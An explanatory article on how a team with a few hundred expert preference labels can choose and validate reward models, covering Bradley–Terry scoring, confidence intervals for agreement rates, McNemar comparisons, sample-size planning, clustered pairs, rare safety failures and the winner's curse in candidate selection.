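# Choosing and validating reward models from a few hundred human labels

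## Reward models and the three jobs of a small label set

A reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, or it takes a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well. They also use them to pick the best of several answers to one prompt (best-of-N selection) and to filter training data. All of these uses need scores for far more answers than people could read.

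Developers check a reward model by comparing its choices with human labels. These labels are plentiful for everyday chat, but in medicine, law and other specialist fields a team may have only a few hundred. It often needs them to build candidate reward models, choose one and measure how good it is.

### From a preference to a score

A labeller usually reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better answer. The prompt, the answers and the mark together make a preference pair. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several interfaces for this. Some offer a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, while others have eight points and don't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly discard how strongly the labeller preferred an answer and keep only which one won. The winning answer is called "chosen" and the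 other "rejected". "Chosen" means only that the answer was better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

Most trained reward models turn these choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry formula gives every answer a positive strength. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an answer of strength 3 beats an answer of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so developers work with the logarithm of the strength and call that the score. With scores a and b, the formula becomes:

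P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by e^a, and it shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities the same, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself.

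Lambert explains that developers build such a scorer by adding a small layer to a language model that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They then train the model on preference pairs to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the human's choice. The penalty on a pair is 0.29 if the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 75% and 1.39 if it gives it 25%, so confident mistakes are penalised most.

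The formula assumes that one number per answer can summarise what people want. The slides of *Lecture 8*, which accompany Lambert's book, list ways real preferences violate this assumption: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

The simplest measure of a reward model is its agreement rate, or accuracy, which is the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the human-preferred answer higher, by any margin. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a model can pick the one right answer among four, where guessing scores 25%, so its percentages are not directly comparable with accuracy on pairs.

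### Scorers, judges and rubrics

A developer can also skip the training and ask an existing language model for a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for such a judge. The model must compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, disregard their order and length, explain its verdict briefly, and finish with A, B or a tie. Prompted judges are attractive to a team with few labels because they require no fitting. But the prompt can be revised endlessly, and each version is in effect a different reward model.

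A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, that a person or a model applies to score an answer. In the legal rubrics studied in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an answer gains points for structure, style and substance and loses them for invented or irrelevant material. Experts wrote those rubrics, but language models now write many too. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), they typically do so in one or a few calls with a single general-purpose prompt. *CDRRM* (2026) describes the field moving from Bradley–Terry scorers, which give a number without reasons, to models that write a critique before scoring, and then to rubrics that organise the critique.

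Trained scorers and prompted judges are both options for a team choosing a reward model. Malik and colleagues ranked both in a single table. A trained scorer with 8 billion parameters came top with 84.1, while the best general-purpose model prompted as a judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79.5. A team cannot tell from the type alone which model will suit its field.

The form of the human label also matters. Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work at three deliberately different levels of quality, sometimes by rubric and sometimes by preference. Preferences put the better version first in 66.9% of comparisons. Rubric scores did so in 54.2%, barely above chance, and took a median of 4.73 minutes each, against 1.92 for a preference. Some of the preferences' advantage may be an artefact of length, because the better versions tended to be longer. After a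 follow-up with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that about two thirds of the preferences' margin over chance was associated with length. Preferences are quick and fairly sensitive, but a rubric leaves a record of why an answer won.

### Why specialist fields have hundreds of labels

General chat produces preference pairs almost as a by-product. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues) drew 16,038 labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. For specialist labels, someone with years of training has to read the answers carefully. *ProMedical* (2026) reports that a physician takes about 30 minutes to assess one pair and check it against a detailed rubric. Three hundred pairs would take 150 hours at that pace, or about ten hours at the lawyers' median pace.

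Prices vary even more than times. An expert oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). At that rate, those 150 hours would cost $75,000. Yang and colleagues valued the 242 hours their lawyers spent on some 3,000 judgements at about $48,500, though much of that time was donated. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians worked for $24 an hour. They spent 632 hours giving each of 7,034 medical pairs three labels and working on rubrics, for a total of $15,172.80. A specialist set can therefore include thousands of labels when each judgement is quick and the experts are affordable, so cost explains much of the shortage but not all of it.

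Recruiting expert annotators is slow. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a medical fact-checking study, spent four weeks recruiting, received 117 proposals, tried out 19 applicants and hired five, who were each available for 3 to 20 hours a week. Careful projects then assign several experts to the same item. *PROSLEX* (2026), a dataset on Indian criminal and civil statutes, started from 33,546 court documents, but its budget limited it to at most 250 cases per section of law. Two legal experts annotated the same cases, and a senior expert settled the final version.

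Narrow scope also keeps label sets small. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 26,804 preference votes from more than 736 clinicians, a very large collection for medicine, but the votes span 76 specialties, an average of about 350 each. Old labels may also become less useful when a team changes its model. Models differ in how they write, so Lambert advises collecting preferences on answers from the model under training or a close relative.

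### The example of 300 pairs

Suppose a team is building a language model for one such field, and experts have labelled 300 preference pairs for it. The team has eight candidate reward models, some of them published scorers and the others prompted judges with different instructions or rubrics. It has fitted none of them on the 300 labels. The team runs all eight on every pair. The weakest picks the experts' choice on 204 pairs (68%) and the strongest on 231 (77%). The team adopts the strongest and wants to report "77% agreement with experts".

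The claim correctly describes what happened on those 300 pairs. But readers will take it as a forecast that the reward model will match the experts' choices on about 77% of new pairs from the same field. Whether the labels can support that forecast depends partly on what else the team used them for.

### Fitting, choosing and testing

Human labels can be used to fit a reward model, choose among finished candidates, or test the final choice. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters or, for a prompted judge, rewriting the instructions after reading its mistakes. The labels used to choose among candidates form the selection set. The test set contains only labels that were not used for fitting or choosing.

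Using the same label for two jobs causes problems. A large model can memorise the pairs it was fitted on, including any labelling mistakes, so its agreement rate on those pairs is a poor guide to its agreement rate on new ones. Choosing among candidates on the pairs used to fit them has a related flaw, because it favours whichever candidate memorised most.

The overlap between choosing and testing is easier to miss because it does harm even when nobody trains anything. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of prompts with identical true quality. Their measured scores on any finite set of labels will differ a little by luck, so picking the highest score tends to pick the luckiest prompt. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures the resulting inflation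 as the score on the selection set minus the accuracy on held-out items. In our example, the winner's 77% was measured on the same 300 labels used to select it.

The guide recommends dividing the labels before starting: 10–20% for developing prompts, 40–60% for comparing a frozen list of candidates, and 20–30% for one final test. The team might split its 300 pairs into 45, 165 and 90. Keeping the test labels separate makes the final agreement rate trustworthy but imprecise, since a single pair out of 90 moves it by more than a percentage point. The comparison is also more likely to pick the wrong candidate with 165 pairs than with all 300.

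### What can be wrong with the 77%

Four sources of error affect a forecast based on the team's figure. First, the sample is small, so another 300 pairs from the same field would give a different percentage even with the same candidate and the same experts. Second, the figure is the best of eight, so it is probably higher than the candidate's true rate. Third, the raters make mistakes and disagree with each other, so the labels are an uncertain standard, and even a human colleague would not agree with all of them. In *ClinAlign*, the three physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of pairs, where coin-flipping would give 25%. Finally, a candidate that agrees with the labels may not be useful for the team's intended task.

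More labels of the same kind would not fix the mismatch. The clinicians in the study by Elhassan and colleagues voted between answers and also scored many of them for harmlessness and accuracy. In 46.0% of votes the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one, and in 39.0% it scored no higher on accuracy. Most of these were ties, and the preferred answer scored lower on harmlessness in only 4.0% of votes and lower on accuracy in only 2.1%. The scores are better evidence that many votes carry no information about safety than that clinicians chose dangerous answers. A reward model could match such votes perfectly without learning to tell a safe answer from an unsafe one.

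A judge can also do well on a summary statistic and still perform poorly at the task itself. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge whose scores correlated moderately with true quality (0.47) captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice. Recognising which prompts tend to get good answers raised the judge's correlation, but best-of-N selection requires telling apart several answers to the same prompt. Agreement on preference pairs avoids this problem because both answers share a prompt. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results. The relationship was much weaker for RLHF training, where they concluded that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

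## Calculated and simulated error of an agreement rate

The team can calculate the sampling error of an agreement rate measured on 300 pairs without collecting more data. The calculation uses the number of labels and the measured agreement rate, and assumes that the pairs are independent draws from the domain where the reward model will be used. Similar calculations show how much two candidates' agreement rates must differ for 300 pairs to distinguish them, and how little the team can conclude from seeing no errors on a few dozen safety pairs.

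### The standard error of a proportion

Suppose a reward model would agree with the experts on a share p of all the pairs they could ever label. Score each labelled pair 1 if the model agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is p. An agreement lies 1 − p above that average and a disagreement lies p below it, so the average squared distance, the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent pairs divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

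standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a true rate of 75% and 300 labels, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws follow a bell-shaped normal curve, and about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Since nobody knows the true rate, people usually put the measured rate into the formula and report that rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Statisticians call this the normal or Wald interval.

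| Labels | Standard error at 75% agreement | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 points | ±12.0 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | ±8.5 points |
| 200 | 3.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 300 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.7 points |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many labels. Going from 300 to 1,000 labels would narrow the team's margin by 2.2 points and take another 350 hours, at the half hour per pair that ProMedical reported for its physicians. The agreement rate has less effect on the margin, which with 300 labels is 5.4 points at 65% agreement and 4.0 points at 85%.

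For the team's best candidate, which agreed with the experts on 231 of 300 pairs, the normal interval runs from 72.2% to 81.8%. On a separate test set of 90 pairs, the same 77% agreement rate would have a margin of error of 8.7 points. Both calculations assume the candidate was chosen before anyone saw the labels. Picking the best of eight breaks that assumption, as the next section discusses. The calculations also don't correct for mistakes in the experts' labels.

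### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

The normal interval works poorly when the measured rate is near 100%, because its standard error is computed from that rate. If a reward model gets 20 out of 20 pairs right, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%.

Edwin Wilson's interval of 1927 avoids both problems. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error computed from the possible true rate. Finding the two ends means solving a quadratic equation. With m for the measured rate and z for 1.96, the solution is:

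centre = (m + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = (z/2n) × √(4n × m(1 − m) + z²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 231 out of 300, z²/n is 0.0128 and z²/2n is 0.0064, so the centre is 0.7764 / 1.0128 = 0.7666. The square root is √(1,200 × 0.1771 + 3.84) = 14.71. Multiplying by 1.96/600 and dividing by 1.0128 gives a half-width of 0.0474. The Wilson interval runs from 71.9% to 81.4%, and its centre is slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 83.9% to 100%.

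The Clopper–Pearson interval of 1934 does not use the normal curve. Its lower end is the true rate at which 231 or more agreements would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 231 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% but makes the intervals somewhat wide. The team's interval runs from 71.8% to 81.6%.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a belief about the rate and updates it with the labels. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start, then after s agreements and n − s disagreements the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. For the team's labels, this is Beta(232, 70). Its middle 95% runs from 71.9% to 81.4%, which matches the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

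All four intervals for the team's candidate agree to within half a point. The methods differ more in smaller samples, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 artificial datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data thousands of times, also fell short, while the Wilson and Beta intervals came close to their nominal coverage.

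This design disadvantages the normal interval. A tenth of the simulated models had accuracies below 5% or above 95%, where that interval can shrink to zero width or extend past 0% or 100%, and few teams would consider a reward model at either extreme. The design also favors the Beta interval, whose prior is the same uniform distribution the accuracies were drawn from. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Beta intervals were too wide in small samples, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the samples grew.

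The normal interval covers the truth more often on real evaluation results than on synthetic data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested the same intervals on synthetic data with pass rates from 2% to 98%, and on small random samples from large benchmarks, where the full benchmark's score served as the truth. With 100 items, the normal interval covered the truth 91.3% of the time on the synthetic data and 94.9% on the real data. Coverage was 87.5% and 92.9% with 50 items, and 69.1% and 84.9% with 15. The Wilson interval's average coverage stayed above 94% at every sample size on both kinds of data.

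The normal interval is therefore good enough for 300 independent pairs and an agreement rate around 77%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it usually suffices when its assumptions hold, but they decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. They argue for replacing it because the alternatives take one line of code and do no worse in large samples. The choice of interval starts to matter when the team breaks its results down, for instance into 20 pairs per subspecialty, or when a candidate gets nearly every pair right.

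### Two reward models on the same pairs

Suppose the runner-up among the eight candidates agreed with the experts on 216 of the 300 pairs, or 72%. Its normal interval, 66.9% to 77.1%, overlaps the winner's. The overlap doesn't settle whether the winner is better, because both candidates judged the same pairs and probably got many of the same hard ones wrong. Only the discordant pairs, on which exactly one of the two was right, provide evidence about which is better.

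Quinn McNemar's test of 1947 uses just these pairs. Write b for the number that only the winner got right and c for the number that only the runner-up got right. If the two candidates were equally good, each discordant pair would be like a fair coin toss and b and c would differ only by luck. The test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

By chance alone, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. In the example, b − c must be 15, since 231 − 216 = 15, but b + c could take many values without changing the two headline percentages. If the candidates differ on 31 pairs, split 23 to 8, the statistic is 7.26 and the p-value is 0.007, which is strong evidence for the winner. If they differ on 61 pairs, split 38 to 23, the statistic is 3.69 and the p-value is 0.055, just short of the usual threshold. If they differ on 101 pairs, split 58 to 43, the p-value is 0.14.

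The test has several versions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in model answers, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. This makes the test more cautious and would lower the 3.69 to 3.21. The exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly, is also cautious. The mid-p version is less cautious than the exact one because it counts only half the probability of the observed split in each tail. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions by enumerating every possible outcome and found that mid-p performed well. The choice matters most when there are few discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, switches to mid-p when there are fewer than 20.

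A p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap, so an interval is more useful. Arawjo recommends one by Douglas Bonett and Robert Price, which adds 1 to each discordant count and 2 to the number of pairs before applying the normal formula. Its coverage never fell below 90% in the simulations. For the 38-to-23 split, the interval for the winner's lead is −0.2 to 10.1 points. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval for paired data, but Arawjo found that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items, which rules it out for a team with 300.

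### How many pairs a comparison needs

The same reasoning, run backwards, gives the number of labels to collect. Let D be the share of pairs that are discordant and g the true gap between the two agreement rates. On each pair, the difference between the candidates' scores is 1, 0 or −1. Its average is g and its variance is D − g². To detect the gap with 80% probability (80% power) in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide. Squaring and solving for n gives:

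n = 7.85 × (D − g²) / g²

With 20% discordant pairs and a gap of 5 points, this is 7.85 × 0.1975 / 0.0025, or about 620 labels.

| True gap | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 |
| 7 points | 150 | 310 | 470 |

The discordant share depends on how similar the candidates are. Two reward models that are each right 75% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would be discordant on 37.5% of pairs. Two versions of one prompt might be discordant on far fewer.

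With its 300 pairs and 20% discordance, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points, but only about a 50% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. A non-significant result would therefore be weak evidence that two candidates are equally good. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which applied McNemar's test to 400 shared items, says to read such a result as "no evidence of effect at n=400", not as proof of no effect.

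Even so, testing both candidates on the same pairs greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. If the team tested candidates at 77% and 72% on separate sets, each set would need about 1,190 pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired calculation needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 depending on how strongly the two models' results were correlated. To benefit from this, a team has to keep each candidate's verdict on every pair, not just the two totals.

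### A published comparison without the discordant counts

In *DualEval*, a system for ranking language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced a problem close to the team's. They wanted to show that their reward model, trained on more than five million preference pairs, matched human preferences better than the public model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They scored both models on the same pairs in four domains, leaving out pairs that people had called a tie. The table below gives their pair counts and accuracies, and adds Wilson intervals and a range of margins for the gap between the accuracies.

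| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary model (95% interval) | Public model (95% interval) | Gap | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% (67–80) | 57.3% (50–64) | 16.6 points | between ±5 and ±11 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% (80–92) | 70.8% (62–78) | 16.7 points | between ±7 and ±11 |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% (65–77) | 65.5% (59–72) | 6.0 points | between ±3 and ±11 |
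| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% (70–78) | 59.6% (55–64) | 14.6 points | between ±4 and ±8 |

The last column is a range because the paper doesn't report discordant counts, but the two accuracies limit what those counts can be. The margin of error is narrowest if the proprietary model got right everything that the public one did, and widest if their mistakes overlapped as little as the totals allow. In coding, mathematics and everyday requests, the proprietary model's lead is larger than even the widest margin, and McNemar's statistic is at least 7.6, above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

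In specialist knowledge, the domain most like the team's, the proprietary model got 143 pairs right and the public model 131. This 12-pair lead would pass McNemar's test if the models differed on 36 pairs or fewer, and fail if they differed on 38 or more. Li and colleagues did not publish this count for any domain. Unrelated mistakes would make it about 87, so the lead passes only if the two models shared a large part of their mistakes. The published figures establish a lead in the other three domains, but in specialist knowledge they are compatible with no lead, so they do not support the paper's conclusion that its model is "substantially more human-aligned" in every domain.

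### How many judgements separate two generators

Human judgements also serve to compare two generators, the language models that write the answers. In that case people read an answer from each generator and say which they prefer, and no reward model is involved. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many such judgements are needed. Let δ be the distance between a generator's true win rate and 50%, with ties left out. Near 50% the standard error of a win rate is about 1/(2√n). A test at the 5% level with 90% power needs δ to be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors, which leads to:

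n = 2.63 / δ²

In Lee's worked example, one generator wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, so δ is 0.06 and the requirement is about 731 judgements. But a pilot this small is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%, so the real requirement could be under 70 judgements or far above 731. The formula is more dependable for planning when δ is the smallest difference that anyone would care about. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study that tests whether model judges favour their own answers, planned this way. It calculated that it needed 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, and Lee's formula gives 117.

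Lee then examined 34 pairs of generators from Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Half of the pairs had margins of 0.32 or more, for which about 26 votes suffice. Six had margins of 0.10 or less, and the median margin among those six would require 506 votes. Finding only the direction of a clear difference takes far fewer votes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) covers 23 pairs of systems with a gap of at least 0.1 in human votes. For 15 of these pairs, samples of 25 votes favored the correct system at least 95% of the time. Seven pairs needed 50 votes and one needed 100. The samples only had to fall on the correct side of 50%, which is an easier standard than statistical significance, and the 0.1 minimum excluded the closest pairs.

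Lee proves that concentrating a small budget of judgements on the most revealing prompts rarely helps. Each judgement contributes information roughly in proportion to the square of the margin on its type of prompt, so if the margins are similar across types, moving judgements from one type to another leaves the total almost unchanged. Neglecting a type is also risky, because the difference might lie there. In the worst case, no plan does substantially better than dividing judgements among the types according to how common they are. Targeting can help when the difference is concentrated in a few types, because a small screening round can find them before most of the judgements are assigned to them. Changing the prompts themselves can help more. MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of curated prompts, had about 1.5 times less variation between prompts than Chatbot Arena for the same pairs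 of generators. Curated prompts make differences easier to detect, but they cover less of what users ask.

These numbers don't carry over directly to reward models, because a label counts as a vote between two reward models only if the pair is discordant, while in Lee's setting every decisive judgement is a vote for one generator or the other. In the earlier example, with 20% discordance and a 5-point gap, the better candidate wins 12.5 of every 20 discordant pairs, or 62.5%, so δ is 0.125. At 90% power, Lee's formula gives 168 discordant pairs, or about 840 labels.

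The team can save expert labels when comparing two reward models in a way that isn't possible with generators. It could run both candidates on a large pool of unlabelled pairs, which takes little compute, and send the experts only the pairs where the candidates pick different answers. The 168 labels would then be enough to tell which candidate is better. They would not give either candidate's agreement rate, because the pairs where both candidates pick the same answer would have no labels.

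### Several pairs from one prompt

All these calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Teams often break that assumption to save effort, since an expert who has read a prompt and three answers can label three pairs almost as easily as one. If a reward model overrates one of the three answers, it may get two of the pairs wrong for the same reason, and the second mistake then adds little new information.

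A standard correction uses the intra-cluster correlation, r, which is 0 when results within a prompt are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. With k pairs from every prompt:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose the team's 300 pairs came from 100 prompts, with three pairs each and an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt. They would be equivalent to 300 / 1.6, or about 188, independent pairs, and the margin around 77% would grow from 4.8 to 6.0 points. If they came from 30 prompts with ten pairs each, they would be equivalent to about 81 independent pairs, and the margin would be 9.2 points. A team can estimate its own correlation from the labels, though only roughly when there are few prompts.

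Bowyer and colleagues simulated this situation by giving each group of questions its own accuracy, scattered around an overall one. Intervals that ignored the grouping, including Wilson's and the simple Beta interval, contained the true value too rarely. The usual correction, a standard error that includes the correlations within each group, also gave too little coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly reached its nominal coverage at every sample size tested, and it had the advantage of assuming the same structure that had generated the data.

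Correlation within prompts has little effect on the standard error when prompts seldom repeat. Lee recomputed the standard errors for the Chatbot Arena votes to allow for this correlation, and the median change was zero. A team that is still planning its labels can avoid the problem by taking one pair from each of 300 prompts. If new prompts take a long time to read, two or three pairs per prompt may be reasonable, provided the reported margin of error accounts for the grouping.

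### Rare failures

An overall agreement rate can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 60 of the team's pairs contrast a safe answer with a dangerous one, and the chosen candidate picks the safe answer every time. The normal interval for its error rate is 0% plus or minus 0. A candidate with a true error rate of e gets through 60 independent pairs without a mistake with probability (1 − e)^60. Setting this to 5% and solving gives:

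e = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

So a reward model that prefers the dangerous answer in nearly one case out of 20 would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. With a true error rate of 3%, a clean record would happen about one time in six. The rule of three approximates the one-sided 95% upper bound as 3/n. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, has an upper limit of 6.0%. A single mistake in the 60 would raise the one-sided bound to 7.7%.

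The bound falls slowly as the number of pairs judged without a mistake grows. To get it below 1%, the team would need 299 such safety pairs, nearly its entire label budget. The bound is higher when pairs share prompts. If the 60 pairs came from 20 prompts and the candidate got either all or none of each prompt's pairs right, there would be only 20 independent tests and the bound would be 14%.

Labelling a random sample of ordinary traffic makes the problem worse because few of the pairs will involve serious danger. If one pair in 50 does, 300 random pairs will contain about six, and a perfect score on six pairs is compatible with an error rate of 39%. The team therefore has to seek out dangerous cases and report the results on them separately. If it also includes them in the overall agreement rate, it must weight them down to their natural frequency, or the 77% will describe a mix of cases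 that doesn't occur in use.

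## The mathematics of choosing the best of several candidates

The team's 77% is the highest of eight measured agreement rates, so the winner's curse probably makes it too high, even though each rate is an unbiased estimate on its own.

Suppose, for example, that two candidates both truly agree with the experts 72% of the time, and chance independently makes each measured rate either 70% or 74% with equal probability. Each measured rate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 74% in three of the four equally likely combinations, so it averages 73%. By reporting the higher rate, the team would overstate agreement by one percentage point on average, even with no mistake in measurement.

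### The size of the inflation

For K candidates with the same true rate, whose measured rates vary around it independently with the same standard error, the expected score of the winner is:

expected highest rate = true rate + m × standard error

Here m is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred.

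Suppose all eight of the team's candidates truly agree with the experts 72% of the time. With 300 labels, the standard error of each score is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 300), or 2.6 points. The highest of the eight scores would be 1.42 standard errors, or 3.7 points, above 72% on average, which is 75.7%. At least one of the eight would reach the team's 77% about one time in five.

A common shortcut replaces m with √(2 ln K), which gives 2.04 for eight candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* warns that this approximation holds only for large K. It is safer to use it as an upper bound, as *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) does.

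The 3.7 points also assume that the candidates' errors are unrelated, which is unlikely because all eight judged the same 300 pairs. Some pairs are hard for almost any reward model, perhaps because the two answers are close or the expert mislabelled them. A sample with more of these pairs than usual lowers all eight rates together. This shared error has no influence on who wins, and it averages out to zero over repeated samples. Only the part of the error that belongs to each candidate alone inflates the winner's score. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of r, that part has a standard error of:

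own error = standard error × √(1 − r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the own error is 1.8 points and the expected inflation falls from 3.7 to 2.6.

The team can estimate the correlation from the verdicts it has saved. Two candidates with the same true rate p and unrelated mistakes would be discordant on a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is 40% when p is 72%. If the actual discordant share is D, the correlation is 1 − D / 2p(1 − p). The 20% discordance assumed in the earlier examples therefore corresponds to a correlation of almost exactly 0.5. Putting this into the formula for the own error makes the true rate cancel out:

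expected inflation = m × √(D / 2n)

| Candidates | Unrelated errors | 20% discordant | 10% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 2.7 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 8 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 32 | 5.4 points | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 6.5 points | 4.6 points | 3.2 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, and halving it takes four times as many labels, as with the margin of error. These figures are upper bounds because they assume that the candidates are equally good. The winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the eight errors, and it is often smaller when true quality helps decide which candidate wins. If one candidate is much better than the rest, it wins whatever its error, and its measured rate has almost no bias.

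### An inflated report and a worse pick

When a team chooses among candidates using noisy scores, it may report too high a score for the one it picks, and it may pick a candidate that is worse than another on its list. One of these errors can be much larger than the other.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,000 benchmarks, each comparing two models on 500 tasks. The models' true success rates were 50.0% and 50.5%. The winner's measured score averaged 51.5%, about 1.2 points above its true rate. The worse model won 43.4% of the time, but choosing the winner gave a true success rate only 0.2 points lower on average than always choosing the better model. When the true gap was 10 points, the better model nearly always won, and the winner's average score was less than 0.01 points above its true rate.

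The loss from a wrong pick can't exceed the gap between the best and worst candidates. If all eight are within a point of each other, the team can lose at most a point. In simulated regressions with up to 100 candidate models, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, found that the inflation in the selected model's score grew with the number of candidates, while the loss from picking a worse model stayed negligible.

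The loss grows with the number of weak candidates, because each one may score higher than the best candidate by luck. Suppose one candidate's true accuracy is 75% and all the others' is 70%, each is scored on the same 300 labels, and each has an own error of 1.8 points. A single weak candidate would outscore the good one about 3% of the time. With seven weak candidates, at least one would do so 12% of the time, for an average loss of 0.6 points. With 99, this would happen 41% of the time, for an average loss of 2.1 points. Adding candidates is worthwhile only if some of them have a real chance of being better.

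Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, found much larger losses on real data when the choice covered many adjustable settings. On 13 benchmarks, they compared a simple version of a classifier, with a single width setting, to a flexible version with a separate width for every input feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one exactly, so with perfectly chosen settings it could never do worse. With settings chosen by cross-validation on roughly a few hundred cases, it was significantly better on only one benchmark. On a heart-disease benchmark with 170 training cases, the flexible version had a better selection score but a higher test error, 22.8% against 16.7% for the simple one.

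Cawley and Talbot argue that when a score is used to choose among candidates, low variance matters more than an absence of bias. This applies to reward models too. A score that overrates every candidate by the same amount misstates their quality but still ranks them correctly. When they tuned a classifier on 100 random validation sets of 64 items each, the chosen settings ranged from far too simple to far too complex. With 256 items per set, the settings clustered around the best values.

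### A separate test set

Scoring the winner on a separate test set is the most dependable remedy for an inflated reported score, because the winner's luck on the selection set doesn't carry over to the test set. This works even if nobody remembers how many candidates the team tried.

The table compares two ways of dividing 300 labels when one candidate is at 75%, the other seven are at 70%, and discordance is 20%. The first row shows the result if the team uses every label to choose.

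| Labels for choosing | Labels for testing | Chance of picking a weaker candidate | Average loss from a wrong pick | 95% margin of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 12% | 0.6 points | no test |
| 200 | 100 | 23% | 1.1 points | ±8.5 points |
| 100 | 200 | 42% | 2.1 points | ±6.0 points |

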